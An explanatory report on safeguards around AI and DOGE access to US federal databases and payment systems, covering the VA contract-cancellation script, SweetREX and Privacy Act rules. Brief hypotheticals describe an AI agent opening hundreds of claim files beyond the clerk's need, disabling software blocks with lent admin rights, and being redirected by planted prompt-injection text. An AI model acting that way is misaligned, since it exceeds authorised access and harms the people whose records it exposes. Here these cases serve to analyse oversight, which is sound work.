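# Safeguards on AI access to government databases and payment systems

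## Government databases, payment systems and the AI tools now given access to them

The US federal government keeps records on nearly everyone who has worked, paid tax or received benefits, and it sends most of its money through a few Treasury computer systems. Laws, agency rules and technical controls limit who may view or change those records. Most of these safeguards were designed for government employees at a keyboard. Since 2025, agencies have opened some of the same systems to small reform teams working quickly. Agencies have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), including software that can act by itself.

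The best-documented failures so far involve people, such as an employee whose account had too many permissions or someone who sent a file without encrypting it. There is much less evidence about AI acting inside these systems, and many claims about how well the safeguards would work against it are inferred from the human cases.

### What the agencies hold

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service (BFS) pays tax refunds, benefits, federal salaries and contractors' invoices. According to the Treasury inspector general's audit *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), BFS made nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal entities in fiscal year 2025. They totaled over $6 trillion and made up more than 88 percent of all federal payments. Other agencies decide whom to pay and send BFS the approved lists, which include names and taxpayer numbers,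 often Social Security numbers in the case of individuals.

Those numbers come from the Numident, a database run by the Social Security Administration (SSA) that covers everyone who has ever received a Social Security number. SSA's staff instruction *Requests for Numident Records* (2023) lists what one record may contain: every name the person has used, date and place of birth, citizenship, race or ethnicity, sex, both parents' names and the date of death. A second SSA database, the Master Earnings File, holds people's earnings as reported by employers and the tax service.

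The Internal Revenue Service holds tax returns, which show a household's income, its dependants and often the bank account for its refund. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps data on the jobs that federal employees hold across agencies.

Most of this is personal data, meaning information that identifies a person or can be linked to one. Official US texts call it personally identifiable information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *DOGE* (2026), a letter to members of Congress dated September 29, counts medical, educational, financial and employment details as personal data when they can be linked to an individual. The letter also lists three properties of data that an agency has to protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means that the wrong people should not read the data, nobody should alter it improperly,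 and it should be there when someone needs it.

A breach of confidentiality is hard to reverse because victims cannot change details such as their birthplace or their mother's birth name. SSA warns its staff that needlessly disclosing a Numident record, which contains these details, greatly increases a person's risk of identity theft.

Altering records can do damage faster. SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit by that agency's inspector general, shows how changing a single field can affect a person's benefits and credit. When a state reports a death, an SSA system compares the name, birth date and Social Security number in the report with the Numident. If they agree within set tolerances, the system records the death and updates the person's payment record automatically. It accepted about 15 million state death reports between fiscal years 2021 and 2025 and rejected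 about 2 million. It rejects reports to avoid wrong entries, which can stop a living person's benefits and lead a bank to close the person's account or a lender to refuse credit.

Deleting records harms the people who need them. A worker whose earnings history has been deleted may be unable to show what pension she is due, and if a payment list is deleted the day before payday, nobody on it gets paid.

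### Executive Order 14158 and the DOGE teams

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). The order renamed an existing technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and established it in the Executive Office of the President, rather than creating a department in the ordinary sense. It also set up a temporary organization within the Service with an 18-month agenda. Each agency head had thirty days to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. These teams sat within the agencies, but their leads coordinated with the US DOGE Service.

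The order's data clause required agency heads to take all necessary steps, as far as the law allowed, to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records and IT systems. The DOGE Service had to "adhere to rigorous data protection standards". The order does not define those standards, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

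The temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, the date fixed in the order. The end date applied only to that organization, and GAO pointed out in September that the DOGE Service and the agency teams could continue. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) therefore slightly oversimplifies in reporting this as DOGE's formal shutdown.

It is still unclear how many people took part. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a separate report published in August, identifies 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. At least 27 were special government employees, temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in a year and often keep outside jobs. At least 128 of the 206 had left those positions by the end of the period.

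The count has large gaps. It leaves out anyone who served only on an agency's own team, though the agency could have given those people direct access to its systems. Ten of the 25 agencies that GAO approached had not supplied the information by July 23, 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but provided none of the documents GAO wanted and did not respond to interview requests. OPM, whose personnel data would have filled some of the gaps, did not respond either. The figure of 206 is therefore a minimum for DOGE staff at the White House, and it does not show how many people could open a particular database. The September letter reports that four agencies told GAO their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but the agencies did not supply enough information for the auditors to establish what the teams could do in them.

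### AI tools and AI agents

An AI tool is any software built on an AI model that reads or processes agency data, whether or not it can act. Examples include a chatbot that drafts letters, which is generative AI, and a program that scores claims for likely fraud, which is predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the federal standards institute's project on securing AI systems, has separate categories for these two types.

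An AI agent is an AI tool that chooses and carries out steps itself, such as querying a database or submitting a form. NIST describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, and it treats groups of agents working together as a further case. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of an agent. It gives a customer service example in which a chatbot can answer a question about an order, while an agent can go into other software and process the return. At a benefits agency, a chatbot could tell a claimant when her payment is due, while an agent could change the bank account that receives it.

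Agencies are using both kinds. Their use of AI reportedly more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Labor and the Air Force were using AI agents by August 2026. How much these tools can read or change depends on how an agency connects them to its data.

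### Four ways an AI tool can reach a record

A hypothetical retired bus driver draws a Social Security pension. Her record holds her Social Security number, birth date, earnings, address and bank account, and an empty field for her date of death.

The simplest way for an AI tool to get a government record is for a person to supply it. A claims clerk pastes the driver's record into a chatbot, or uploads it as a file, and asks for a summary. The tool receives what the clerk selected and has no access to the original. The driver's data may now also be stored on the chatbot operator's servers, and the clerk may act on a summary that is wrong. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) describes a rough human parallel at the Treasury, where a DOGE team employee without an account looked "over the shoulder" of BFS staff, who opened payment systems on request. BFS could not afterwards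 give GAO a full list of what the employee had seen, because such viewing leaves no log entry tied to the viewer. Pasting probably creates a similar blind spot, because the agency's log would show that the clerk opened the record but not where the text went next.

Alternatively, the agency copies all or much of a database and lets the tool work on the copy. The tool then can't tamper directly with the driver's pension, because changes to the copy don't alter the original. But her privacy is worse off, because the copy exposes everyone's records rather than the single record the clerk exposed, and the original's restrictions and logs don't protect the copy unless somebody rebuilds them there. The best-known allegation of this kind involves access by people, not AI. WBHM's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* describes a complaint alleging that a former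 DOGE employee at SSA asked the agency in June 2025 to copy the Numident to a private space within its cloud, where former DOGE officials would have unfettered access.

A tool with its own account works on the live system, and the danger to the driver depends mostly on the account's permissions. A read-only account lets its user see data, while a read and write account also lets the user add, modify or delete them. If the tool can write, one mistaken match is enough to fill in the driver's date of death. People can also grant the wrong level of access by mistake. BFS gave a second DOGE team employee an account that was supposed to be read-only, but GAO found that in one payment system the account could modify data, including payment amounts, from January 31 to February 1, 2025. An administrator had misread a request that the requester had amended several times. GAO found no sign that the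 employee changed anything. Giving an AI tool a separate account does have one clear advantage, because the log can show the tool's actions under its own name.

An agent working with delegated credentials loses that advantage. Delegated credentials are some or all of a person's login rights, lent to an AI agent so that it can act in that person's name. If the clerk lends the agent all of her rights, it can open the driver's claim, consult other databases and submit a change of bank account wherever she could. Unless the agency has arranged to record which actions were the agent's, they will be logged as the clerk's. The agent also reads whatever other people have put into the file, which may include text planted to redirect it (prompt injection).

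These routes carry different kinds of risk, so they can't be ranked simply from safe to dangerous. A copy of the full Numident threatens the confidentiality of far more people than an agent that can open one claim at a time, but only the agent could stop the driver's pension. Judging a particular tool therefore requires knowing at least how many records it can read and whether it can change them. For an agent, it would also be useful to know whose name goes into the log.

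### Kinds of safeguard, and two tests

Preventive safeguards stop an action, detective safeguards reveal it, and remedial safeguards give redress afterwards. For the bus driver, a rule giving the tool's account read-only access is preventive. A log that someone reviews each morning is detective, and an appeal that restores her pension with back pay is remedial. Treasury OIG notes that the White House budget office requires federal payment systems to have controls that both prevent and detect improper payments.

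The distinction leads to a test for any safeguard, which is whether it acts before the harm is done. A safeguard can pass this test for one harm and fail it for another. A log review on Tuesday morning may catch a false date of death entered on Monday, in time to save the next pension payment. It comes too late if someone copied the driver's record on Monday, because correcting the record does not undo the copying. BFS corrected the mistaken write access within a day, and its officials believed that the employee had never noticed having it. A day was fast enough in that case, but an agent that tried out what its account allowed could have submitted many changes in the same time. This is an inference, and no such event appears in either audit of the Treasury systems.

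Another test of a safeguard is whether the official who wants access can waive it. In section 4(c) of Executive Order 14158, Trump displaced all earlier executive orders and regulations that might block the DOGE Service's access, to the extent that a president can amend them directly. Acts of Congress stayed in force because a president cannot repeal them by order. A safeguard's legal source is therefore a fair first guide to its strength. The head of an agency can override a bureau's own procedure, and the President can override an executive order, but only Congress can set aside a statute, at least on paper. Even a statute works only if someone is willing to refuse a request or bring a case.

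SSA's handling of death reports does quite well on both counts. A statute requires the agency to independently verify outside information before it cuts anyone's payments, so the check comes before the harm and the commissioner cannot drop it. But the check SSA OIG describes applies to outside reports. A person or an agent with write access to the driver's record might be able to enter a date of death directly, without any report to verify.

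A software block restricts only those who lack the rights to switch it off, and an agency head can usually order an administrator who has those rights to use them. The 2025 order also made agency heads responsible for providing full and prompt access. If an administrator gives an AI agent the same rights, the agent can switch off the block too.

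## How AI was used in the restructuring of federal agencies

In the best-known uses of AI in the 2025 restructuring, a language model read contracts, regulations or spending data, typically to produce a list or a draft, and officials decided what to do next. No AI agent is known to have changed a payment or a benefit record in these cases. In the Treasury episode that GAO audited, a DOGE team employee, not an AI agent, briefly had write access to a payment system.

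The evidence varies by project, from published code and an interview with the programmer for one to little more than the accounts of two unnamed people for another.

### The Veterans Affairs contract script

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it relies on private companies for much of the work that supports them. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The VA had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, began working at the VA for DOGE on March 17. By the next day he had written, with the help of AI, the first version of a program to sort the contracts. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

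In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an examination of the code and the contracts the code had flagged. Lavingia spoke on the record and had already posted a version of the script publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the script's workings are documented, including the wording of its instructions.

The script put each contract through a general-purpose OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. A companion ProPublica article on the prompts estimated this at roughly 2,500 words, though at normal English word lengths it is probably nearer 1,700. That covers only the first few pages, which contain little more than summary information. Other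 OpenAI models could take inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

The model misread the value of about 1,100 contracts, listing each at $34 million when some were worth as little as $35,000. Together, those entries would total more than $37 billion. In some cases the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the text. This step didn't require a language model, because USAspending, a public database, already lists contract values. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the figures.

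The errors of judgment are more serious, I would say, because they came from the instructions.

The most influential instruction in the prompt for reviewing Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts was to spare those "directly supporting patient care", but the prompt did not explain how VA hospitals work or which contracts federal law requires. As a result, the model flagged internet service for VA offices as several layers removed from clinical care. It also flagged audit and compliance work and a core part of the VA's procurement system.

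In one case, the model labeled every field "not found" on the first pass. It still marked the contract "munchable", on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and it described the lifts as critical safety devices. A safer script would have sent any contract with missing details to a person.

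ProPublica found that the only clarifications added to the prompt because of past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one was probably added after a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. The script also flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves, at a time when the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut around 80,000 jobs.

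A current model could read every contract in full and would probably get most of the values right, but it would still be applying a rule that makes a hospital system's internet connection look dispensable.

### What happened to the flagged contracts

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts but could not cancel any. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and he said no contract ended "without human review". The VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before a decision. Employees speaking anonymously told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

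ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the contracts the script flagged were canceled. One paid for the upkeep of a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and another for blood sample analysis in a research project. The script may not have caused these cancellations, since officials were also working from other lists.

The value of the human review depended partly on how long reviewers had. The VA's inspector general reported on the cancellations in September 2026, and *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) drew attention to the deadlines. According to a blog's summary of the findings, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), officials received 1,049 contract actions on February 21, 2025, and had less than 11 hours to review them, clear them with deputy under secretaries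 and report back. That is about 95 an hour across the department. Some offices did not finish, and one director told the inspectors that VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed anyway.

This happened more than three weeks before Lavingia arrived, so the script cannot have produced that list. An internal email that limited staff to 255 characters when defending a contract also predates the script. The pressure continued afterwards, with at least 47 orders to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts between February and June. But it is not known how long anyone spent checking the script's recommendations.

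The inspector general found that the VA had terminated 435 contract actions, worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 under review (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). An action can be a single order under a larger contract. The department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee had earlier counted 655 canceled contracts, according to ProPublica. These totals cover cancellations from any cause, so they don't measure the script's effect.

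The inflated total is worth comparing with the script's $34 million errors because badly wrong contract values could evidently reach Congress without a language model. The VA's figures listed one action worth about $74 million at more than $21 billion. Bureaucracy Times attributes such mistakes to a dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who did not know contracting terms. Heckman reports that the inspector general found the terminations generally complied with procedural requirements, but that does not show that the VA chose the right contracts to end.

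### Spending data at the Education Department

The Education Department case involves more sensitive data, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, a February 2025 Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald, relies on two unnamed people for its account of the case. They said DOGE representatives had fed internal financial data and personal data on people who manage grants into AI software. The team wanted to examine every dollar the department paid out and find possible cuts. It used the software through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

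*Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) quotes department spokesperson Madi Biedermann's reply that there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on". Her reply denied wrongdoing but did not establish which data were entered. The use of Azure also reveals little about how much control the department had over the data, because an agency can run a model inside its own cloud account, under its own access rules, or send data to a service that it controls far less.

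This case therefore counts as reported rather than documented. There is no published prompt or output, as there is for the VA, and no contract or grant that can be traced to the software's advice.

### Choosing regulations to repeal

Another tool, SweetREX, searched for federal regulations that agencies could delete. DOGE presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose rules cover matters such as sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. Its main developer, Christopher Sweet, had until recently been a third-year university student. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* reports that Sweet told colleagues the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini models.

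The legal group Democracy Forward used freedom of information requests to obtain HUD records that describe the design, including *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). For each section of a regulation, the software fetched the statutes cited as the section's legal authority and gave them to the model, which returned a yes or no on whether the section was "statutorily required". The model could also mark individual clauses for deletion. Staff then reviewed a spreadsheet with one row per section, and the software turned their answers into a marked-up regulation and a draft notice for publication. At later stages, it would group public comments and draft the final rule.

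The privacy risk was low because the inputs were public legal texts. The weak point was the test of whether a regulation was required. Congress often lets an agency decide whether to issue a regulation, so one can be lawful and useful without being required. Even if the model correctly finds that a regulation is not required, that is a poor reason to repeal it. Several of the nine criteria behind the analysis were also not legal questions, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits and whether it impeded innovation.

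DOGE promised in a presentation that agency staff would make every decision, but the instructions to those staff described deletion as "the default case". Reviewers who agreed with the tool that a section should be deleted didn't have to explain why. They had to write three or four sentences to keep a section against the tool's advice, but only about one to delete a section the tool had advised keeping. This gave reviewers with hundreds of rows to get through a real incentive to agree to deletions.

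It is less clear how widely agencies used the tool. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* relays a July 2025 Washington Post report on a DOGE presentation that set a goal of deleting half of all federal regulations. The presentation credited the tool with decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD and with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These figures come from the tool's promoters, but three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that their department had recently used it. One employee said the AI had made several errors, including about whether language went beyond the statute, according to The Daily Beast. HUD's spokesperson said the intent was to supplement staff judgment, not replace it.

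Nobody has shown that SweetREX led to the removal of any rule. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop, for *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, that it is impossible to tell from the documents or the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether it did. According to the documents, SweetREX reduces the time needed by 93 percent. A former Labor Department official thought the comparison with human work was badly off, because analyzing comments on a rule often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

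The Transportation Department also tried using AI to write rules. In a demonstration that unnamed staff described to ProPublica, a presenter had Gemini draft a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that announces a planned regulation. The draft looked like such a notice but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter expected staff to catch any errors.

### Plans to link the databases

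Each of these tools worked on material supplied by a single agency. The administration also wanted agencies to share data with one another, which would increase the amount of data that future tools could access.

On March 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. A silo here is data that one office holds and others cannot use. The January order had required access for the DOGE Service, and the March order extended access to any federal official designated by the President or an agency head to find waste, fraud and abuse. It directed agencies to allow unclassified records to be shared and consolidated, and to rescind or modify internal guidance that hindered this. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. Like the January order, it applied only as far as the law allowed.

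The order grants access to officials and not to software. An AI agent could presumably still get that access through an official's delegated credentials.

WIRED reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE staff at the Internal Revenue Service were planning to build a single interface that would give other software access to the agency's data. The whistleblower's allegation about Social Security data concerns copying one database to the cloud rather than joining several.

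To compare the retired bus driver's pension, tax return and old personnel file, an official now has to go to three agencies. If the records were linked, one query could return all three. This could help her by revealing that someone else was using her Social Security number. But a wrong match could attach another person's death or debt to her name and spread the mistake to every agency that relied on it.

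### AI tools in use by late 2026

Agencies now use AI in routine work as well as in reform projects. Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but these inventories are not complete. FedScoop found no entry for SweetREX in HUD's inventory, although employees said they had worked with the tool. HUD may have dropped it or may never have reported it.

Government-wide purchasing deals have made AI cheap for agencies to try. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. For 47 cents per agency, Google offered a Gemini package that employees could use to build their own AI agents. These deals do not include access to government records.

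Named AI deployments at the agencies with the most sensitive data mostly involve reading, scoring or answering questions. The Treasury said in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in check fraud over the previous fiscal year. This is predictive AI, which picks out suspicious checks. In 2025, the Social Security Administration introduced an AI phone agent for callers to its national number. In November 2025, the software company Salesforce said the IRS was adopting its AI agents in offices including Appeals and Chief Counsel. The agents would search and summarize case material, and people would still make the final decisions.

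HUD has proposed a tool that would use existing case records to draft summaries and suggest email replies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. A draft changes nothing until an employee sends or saves it, so the tool, unlike an agent that closes cases or updates addresses, does not need permission to alter the underlying case.

The word "agent" in a product's name does not show which of these arrangements an agency has chosen. A system also does not need AI to write to a database. For example, the Social Security program that records state death reports follows fixed rules.

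### The dispute over speed and access

The government's case for using AI starts with the volume of work. Lavingia argued that nobody could review the VA's contracts by hand within 30 days, and the department called the review a "commonsense precedent". Slow decisions also harm veterans. In a March 2025 email obtained by ProPublica, a top VA official wrote that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3 percent of recent claims, and the official hoped that AI and other automation could raise that share to 30 percent and beyond. For a disabled veteran waiting for money, a faster decision could matter more than a marginal risk to privacy.

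Agencies have good reason to share data, since the agency that pays a person often isn't the one that learns of the person's death. In January 2025 the Treasury reported that five months of access to Social Security's full death records had helped it prevent or recover $31 million in improper payments. Congress had granted that access by statute for a limited period and a defined purpose, so the result supports sharing but doesn't show that agencies need to merge their databases or open them to a wide group of officials.

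Critics of the VA script object more to the task it was used for than to automation itself. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government AI, doubted that off-the-shelf language models were reliable enough for something so complex. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that AI "gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong". The general complaint about reliability has weakened because models have improved a great deal since the ones Lavingia used, but the objection to using a model to judge which services a hospital can do without, based on a few pages and a vague rule, is as strong as before.

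An agency's use of AI can also be hard to explain. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that an agency using a commercial model such as Gemini is unlikely to know fully how the company trained it. Rulemaking is supposed to be open to public scrutiny, but agencies often buy software without a thorough check of that kind. An agency could partly address the objection by publishing its prompts and the model's output, much as Lavingia published his script. Publishing the script also prompted VA contractors to write to him asking how to keep their contracts from being cut.

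Privacy groups are more concerned with what happens to the records. In May 2026 EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology urged HUD to abandon its case-drafting tool, which came with plans to collect new categories of personal data. They argued that the changes could affect every existing use of the data in the system. HUD had at least announced the plan and invited comments before using the tool on case files, which gave outsiders a chance to object.

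## What the Privacy Act and related laws allow

The Privacy Act of 1974 often requires an agency to make an announcement when it plans a new use for people's records, as HUD did with its case-drafting tool. Congress passed the Act after Watergate, and it is still the general law on what federal agencies may do with personal data. A separate, stricter law covers tax information, and the E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of new computer systems in writing.

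All three laws are older than today's AI tools, but that matters less than one might expect. Stuessy (2023) notes in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an overview for Congress, that the Act's idea of privacy depends on the content of information, not on whether it is on paper or electronic. An official can therefore ask the same questions about an AI tool as about paper records: whether the information is in a system of records, whether anyone would disclose it, and if so, whether an exception applies.

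### Systems of records

*The Privacy Act of 1974*, in the Justice Department's edition, defines a system of records as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. A retired bus driver's pension file belongs to such a system because clerks look it up by her Social Security number, but a box of complaint letters filed by date is not one, even if a letter names her. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so someone on a student visa generally can't invoke it.

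Whether records form a "system of records" under the Privacy Act depends on how staff retrieve them in practice. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the mere ability to search by name does not create such a system. That distinction was workable when going through a box of letters took an afternoon. An AI search tool can find every letter about a person in seconds, and if staff start looking people up that way, the letters probably become a system of records. No court appears to have applied the test to such a tool.

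An AI tool's output can also form a new system of records. If a tool gives each claimant a fraud score and the agency looks up the scores by Social Security number, they easily meet the statute's definition. A search index is harder to classify because indexes for language models often store passages as lists of numbers that represent meaning, with no field for a name. But if the clerk types the driver's name and her file comes up, the clerk is still retrieving it by name.

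Agencies have applied the Privacy Act's notice requirement to their chatbots in different ways. The General Services Administration, or GSA (2026), decided that its USAi chat service needs no system of records notice because staff do not regularly retrieve personal data from it by an identifier. The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) applies one notice to employees' account details, while personal data in prompts stays under the notice for the system it came from. The Postal Service revised an existing notice to add a chat assistant for its employees, according to PolicyRisk's *Postal Service Adds AI Chatbot to Employee Privacy Records System* (2025).

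These are the agencies' own readings of the law, and no court has endorsed them. Treasury's approach has a practical weakness, because people who read a notice that predates the chatbot can't tell from it that their data may pass through one.

A separate law governs which AI materials agencies must preserve. The National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026) introduced guidance on this in August. Under this guidance, saved prompts are likely federal records if employees circulate them or use them for official purposes. The guidance expressly does not cover privacy, so an agency may have to keep a prompt that the Privacy Act does not protect.

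### Sending a record to a vendor's model

The Act bars an agency from disclosing a record from such a system to any person or other agency unless the individual requests or consents to the disclosure in writing or one of twelve exceptions applies. If a clerk pastes the driver's file into a personal chatbot account, the company running the chatbot receives it. Frazier argues that entering personal data into an AI system likely counts as disclosure, because courts have applied the term to granting access to a record as well as transferring it. Frazier considers it less clear whether the same is true of a model running on government computers.

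The argument is convincing for a consumer account but less clear for a service under contract, where the agency can say that the vendor only processes data on its behalf. The Treasury Department takes roughly this position. It says that what employees enter remains in its custody and control and that OpenAI does not train models on it. The system deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days. But GSA lists prompts and responses among the information it shares with AI service providers. Contract terms like Treasury's reduce the risk to the driver, but none of the twelve exceptions covers a vendor just because it has promised confidentiality.

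The provision on contractors, subsection (m), only partly fills the gap. When a contractor operates a system of records for an agency, the agency must apply the Act's requirements to that system, and the contractor's staff count as agency employees for the criminal penalties. Subsection (m) clearly covers a company that hosts the whole pension database and runs an AI tool on it, but it may not cover one that supplies a general chat service if the agency has decided that the service isn't a system of records. Agencies can avoid much of this uncertainty by announcing disclosures to contractors as a routine use, as many already do.

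If the agency runs the model itself, no outsider receives the driver's file, so the legal question is mostly which employees see the output.

### Need to know when an agent runs the query

The exception in subsection (b)(1) lets an agency disclose a record to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties", so a login or a senior title is not enough. Frazier argued that the exception could not cover DOGE staff at the Education Department because they weren't its employees. That argument is weaker for a team member with a valid appointment at the agency, in which case the main question is whether the member needs the record for their duties. Courts have since considered both employment status and need in lawsuits over DOGE access.

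An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so it has no duties of its own in the statute's sense. The natural reading is that the need must belong to a person, usually whoever set the task. If the driver's clerk asks an agent to update the driver's address, the clerk's need covers the driver's file. If the agent also opens 400 other claims to see how clerks handled similar changes, it opens files that no employee needed. It is an open question whether the agency has disclosed those files if no person reads them. If the agent quotes a neighbor's claim in its reply, the agency has probably shown the clerk a record she had no need to see.

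An agent that runs overnight on a schedule is a harder case because nobody asked for a particular file. The agency could point to the official in charge of the program, but that official's responsibilities might cover every claim in the database, in which case the exception would hardly restrict the agent.

### Routine uses and public notices

Subsection (b)(3) of the Privacy Act allows disclosure outside the agency for a routine use, meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must list each routine use in its system of records notice. It must announce any new routine use in the Federal Register at least 30 days in advance and accept comments. For a new system of records or a significant change to an existing one, it must also notify OMB and two congressional committees.

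PolicyRisk's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2026) describes a notice that lets the council that coordinates federal inspectors general send records to Treasury's Do Not Pay system, which helps agencies catch improper payments. The council published the notice on January 30, 2026, and set the changes to take effect on March 2.

Agencies write their own routine uses, so this exception is very flexible. The main legal limit is that the new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, and courts have differed over how close the two purposes must be. Checking whether the driver is still alive is compatible with paying her pension, but giving her file to a company to train its commercial products probably isn't.

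The 30-day rule applies to routine uses, so it may not cover an AI tool that operates entirely inside the agency under the need-to-know exception. The notice must still describe how the agency stores records, retrieves them, and controls access to them. If the tool changes those practices, the agency should revise the notice.

### Accounting for disclosures and protecting records

Under subsection (c), the agency must record the date, nature and purpose of a disclosure and the recipient's name and address. It must keep this accounting for five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer. ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, lists the accounting in its *Privacy Act* among the things a person can request. The agency does not have to account for need-to-know access within the agency. The driver could therefore find out that her file went to the Treasury, but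 not that her own agency's AI agent had read it 40 times.

If a prompt sent to a vendor counts as a disclosure under a routine use, a chat history that disappears after 30 days cannot serve as the accounting of disclosures that the Privacy Act requires. But Treasury forwards prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to its security center, and those records might supply the missing details if the center keeps them long enough.

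Subsection (e)(10) requires "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against anticipated threats that could cause substantial harm or unfairness. The wording is broad enough to cover AI tools without an amendment. Prompt injection is well known, so an agency could hardly claim that it didn't anticipate the threat. But the Act does not specify which controls are appropriate, and GAO found in its report on AI and privacy that OMB's government-wide AI guidance does not specify the known types of privacy risk that agencies should consider.

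### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act covers some systems that the retrieval test excludes. It requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. An agency also needs one before it uses technology to ask ten or more people the same questions and collect identifiable answers. GAO describes the assessment as an analysis of how a system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information. GSA prepared one for USAi even though it had decided the service needed no system of records notice.

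An assessment can reveal a risk early. Treasury's assessment identifies the risk that an employee will upload restricted personal data to ChatGPT, and its listed controls include a required course and a user agreement. However, the agency assesses its own system, and the law does not require an outside body to approve the result.

The Treasury document also shows that an accurate assessment can be incomplete. Its checklist of personal data includes employees' names, work email addresses and internet addresses, but not Social Security numbers or tax information. Treasury relies on the source systems' assessments to cover any personal data in prompts. Yet employees may use ChatGPT on "all but the highest sensitivity data sets". For an AI agent connected directly to a claims database, the claims system's assessment would matter more than the chatbot's. GSA requires a separate review of any system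 that sends data to USAi through its programming interface.

### Comparing 100,000 benefit files with wage data

Suppose agency A pays disability benefits and agency B keeps wage reports from employers. An AI agent at A compares 100,000 benefit files with B's data to find people who earn too much to qualify. Under the Privacy Act, this is a matching program because it compares two automated systems of records to check eligibility for a federal benefit. The Act has no exemption for AI and no minimum number of records.

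Before the agent may run the comparison, the agencies have to do the following:

1. Agency A prepares a privacy impact assessment if it is buying or building the agent, and checks whether existing systems need an updated one.
2. Agency B makes sure that its system of records notice includes a routine use for sending wage data to A. If it doesn't, B announces one and takes comments for 30 days.
3. Agency A revises its own notice if the agent will add new kinds of records or sources to the benefit files.
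4. The agencies analyze costs and benefits, unless a board waives the analysis in writing or a statute specifically requires the match.
5. They sign a matching agreement that covers the legal authority, expected savings, data fields, approximate number of records, and start and end dates. It also has to set rules for security, accuracy, copying and deletion, and give GAO access for monitoring.
6. A Data Integrity Board at each agency approves the agreement. The agency head appoints senior officials to the board, and the inspector general is a member but can't chair it.
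7. The agencies notify OMB and Congress of the new program, send the agreement to the two committees and wait 30 days.
8. Agency A tells applicants and current recipients that it may check their information through matching.

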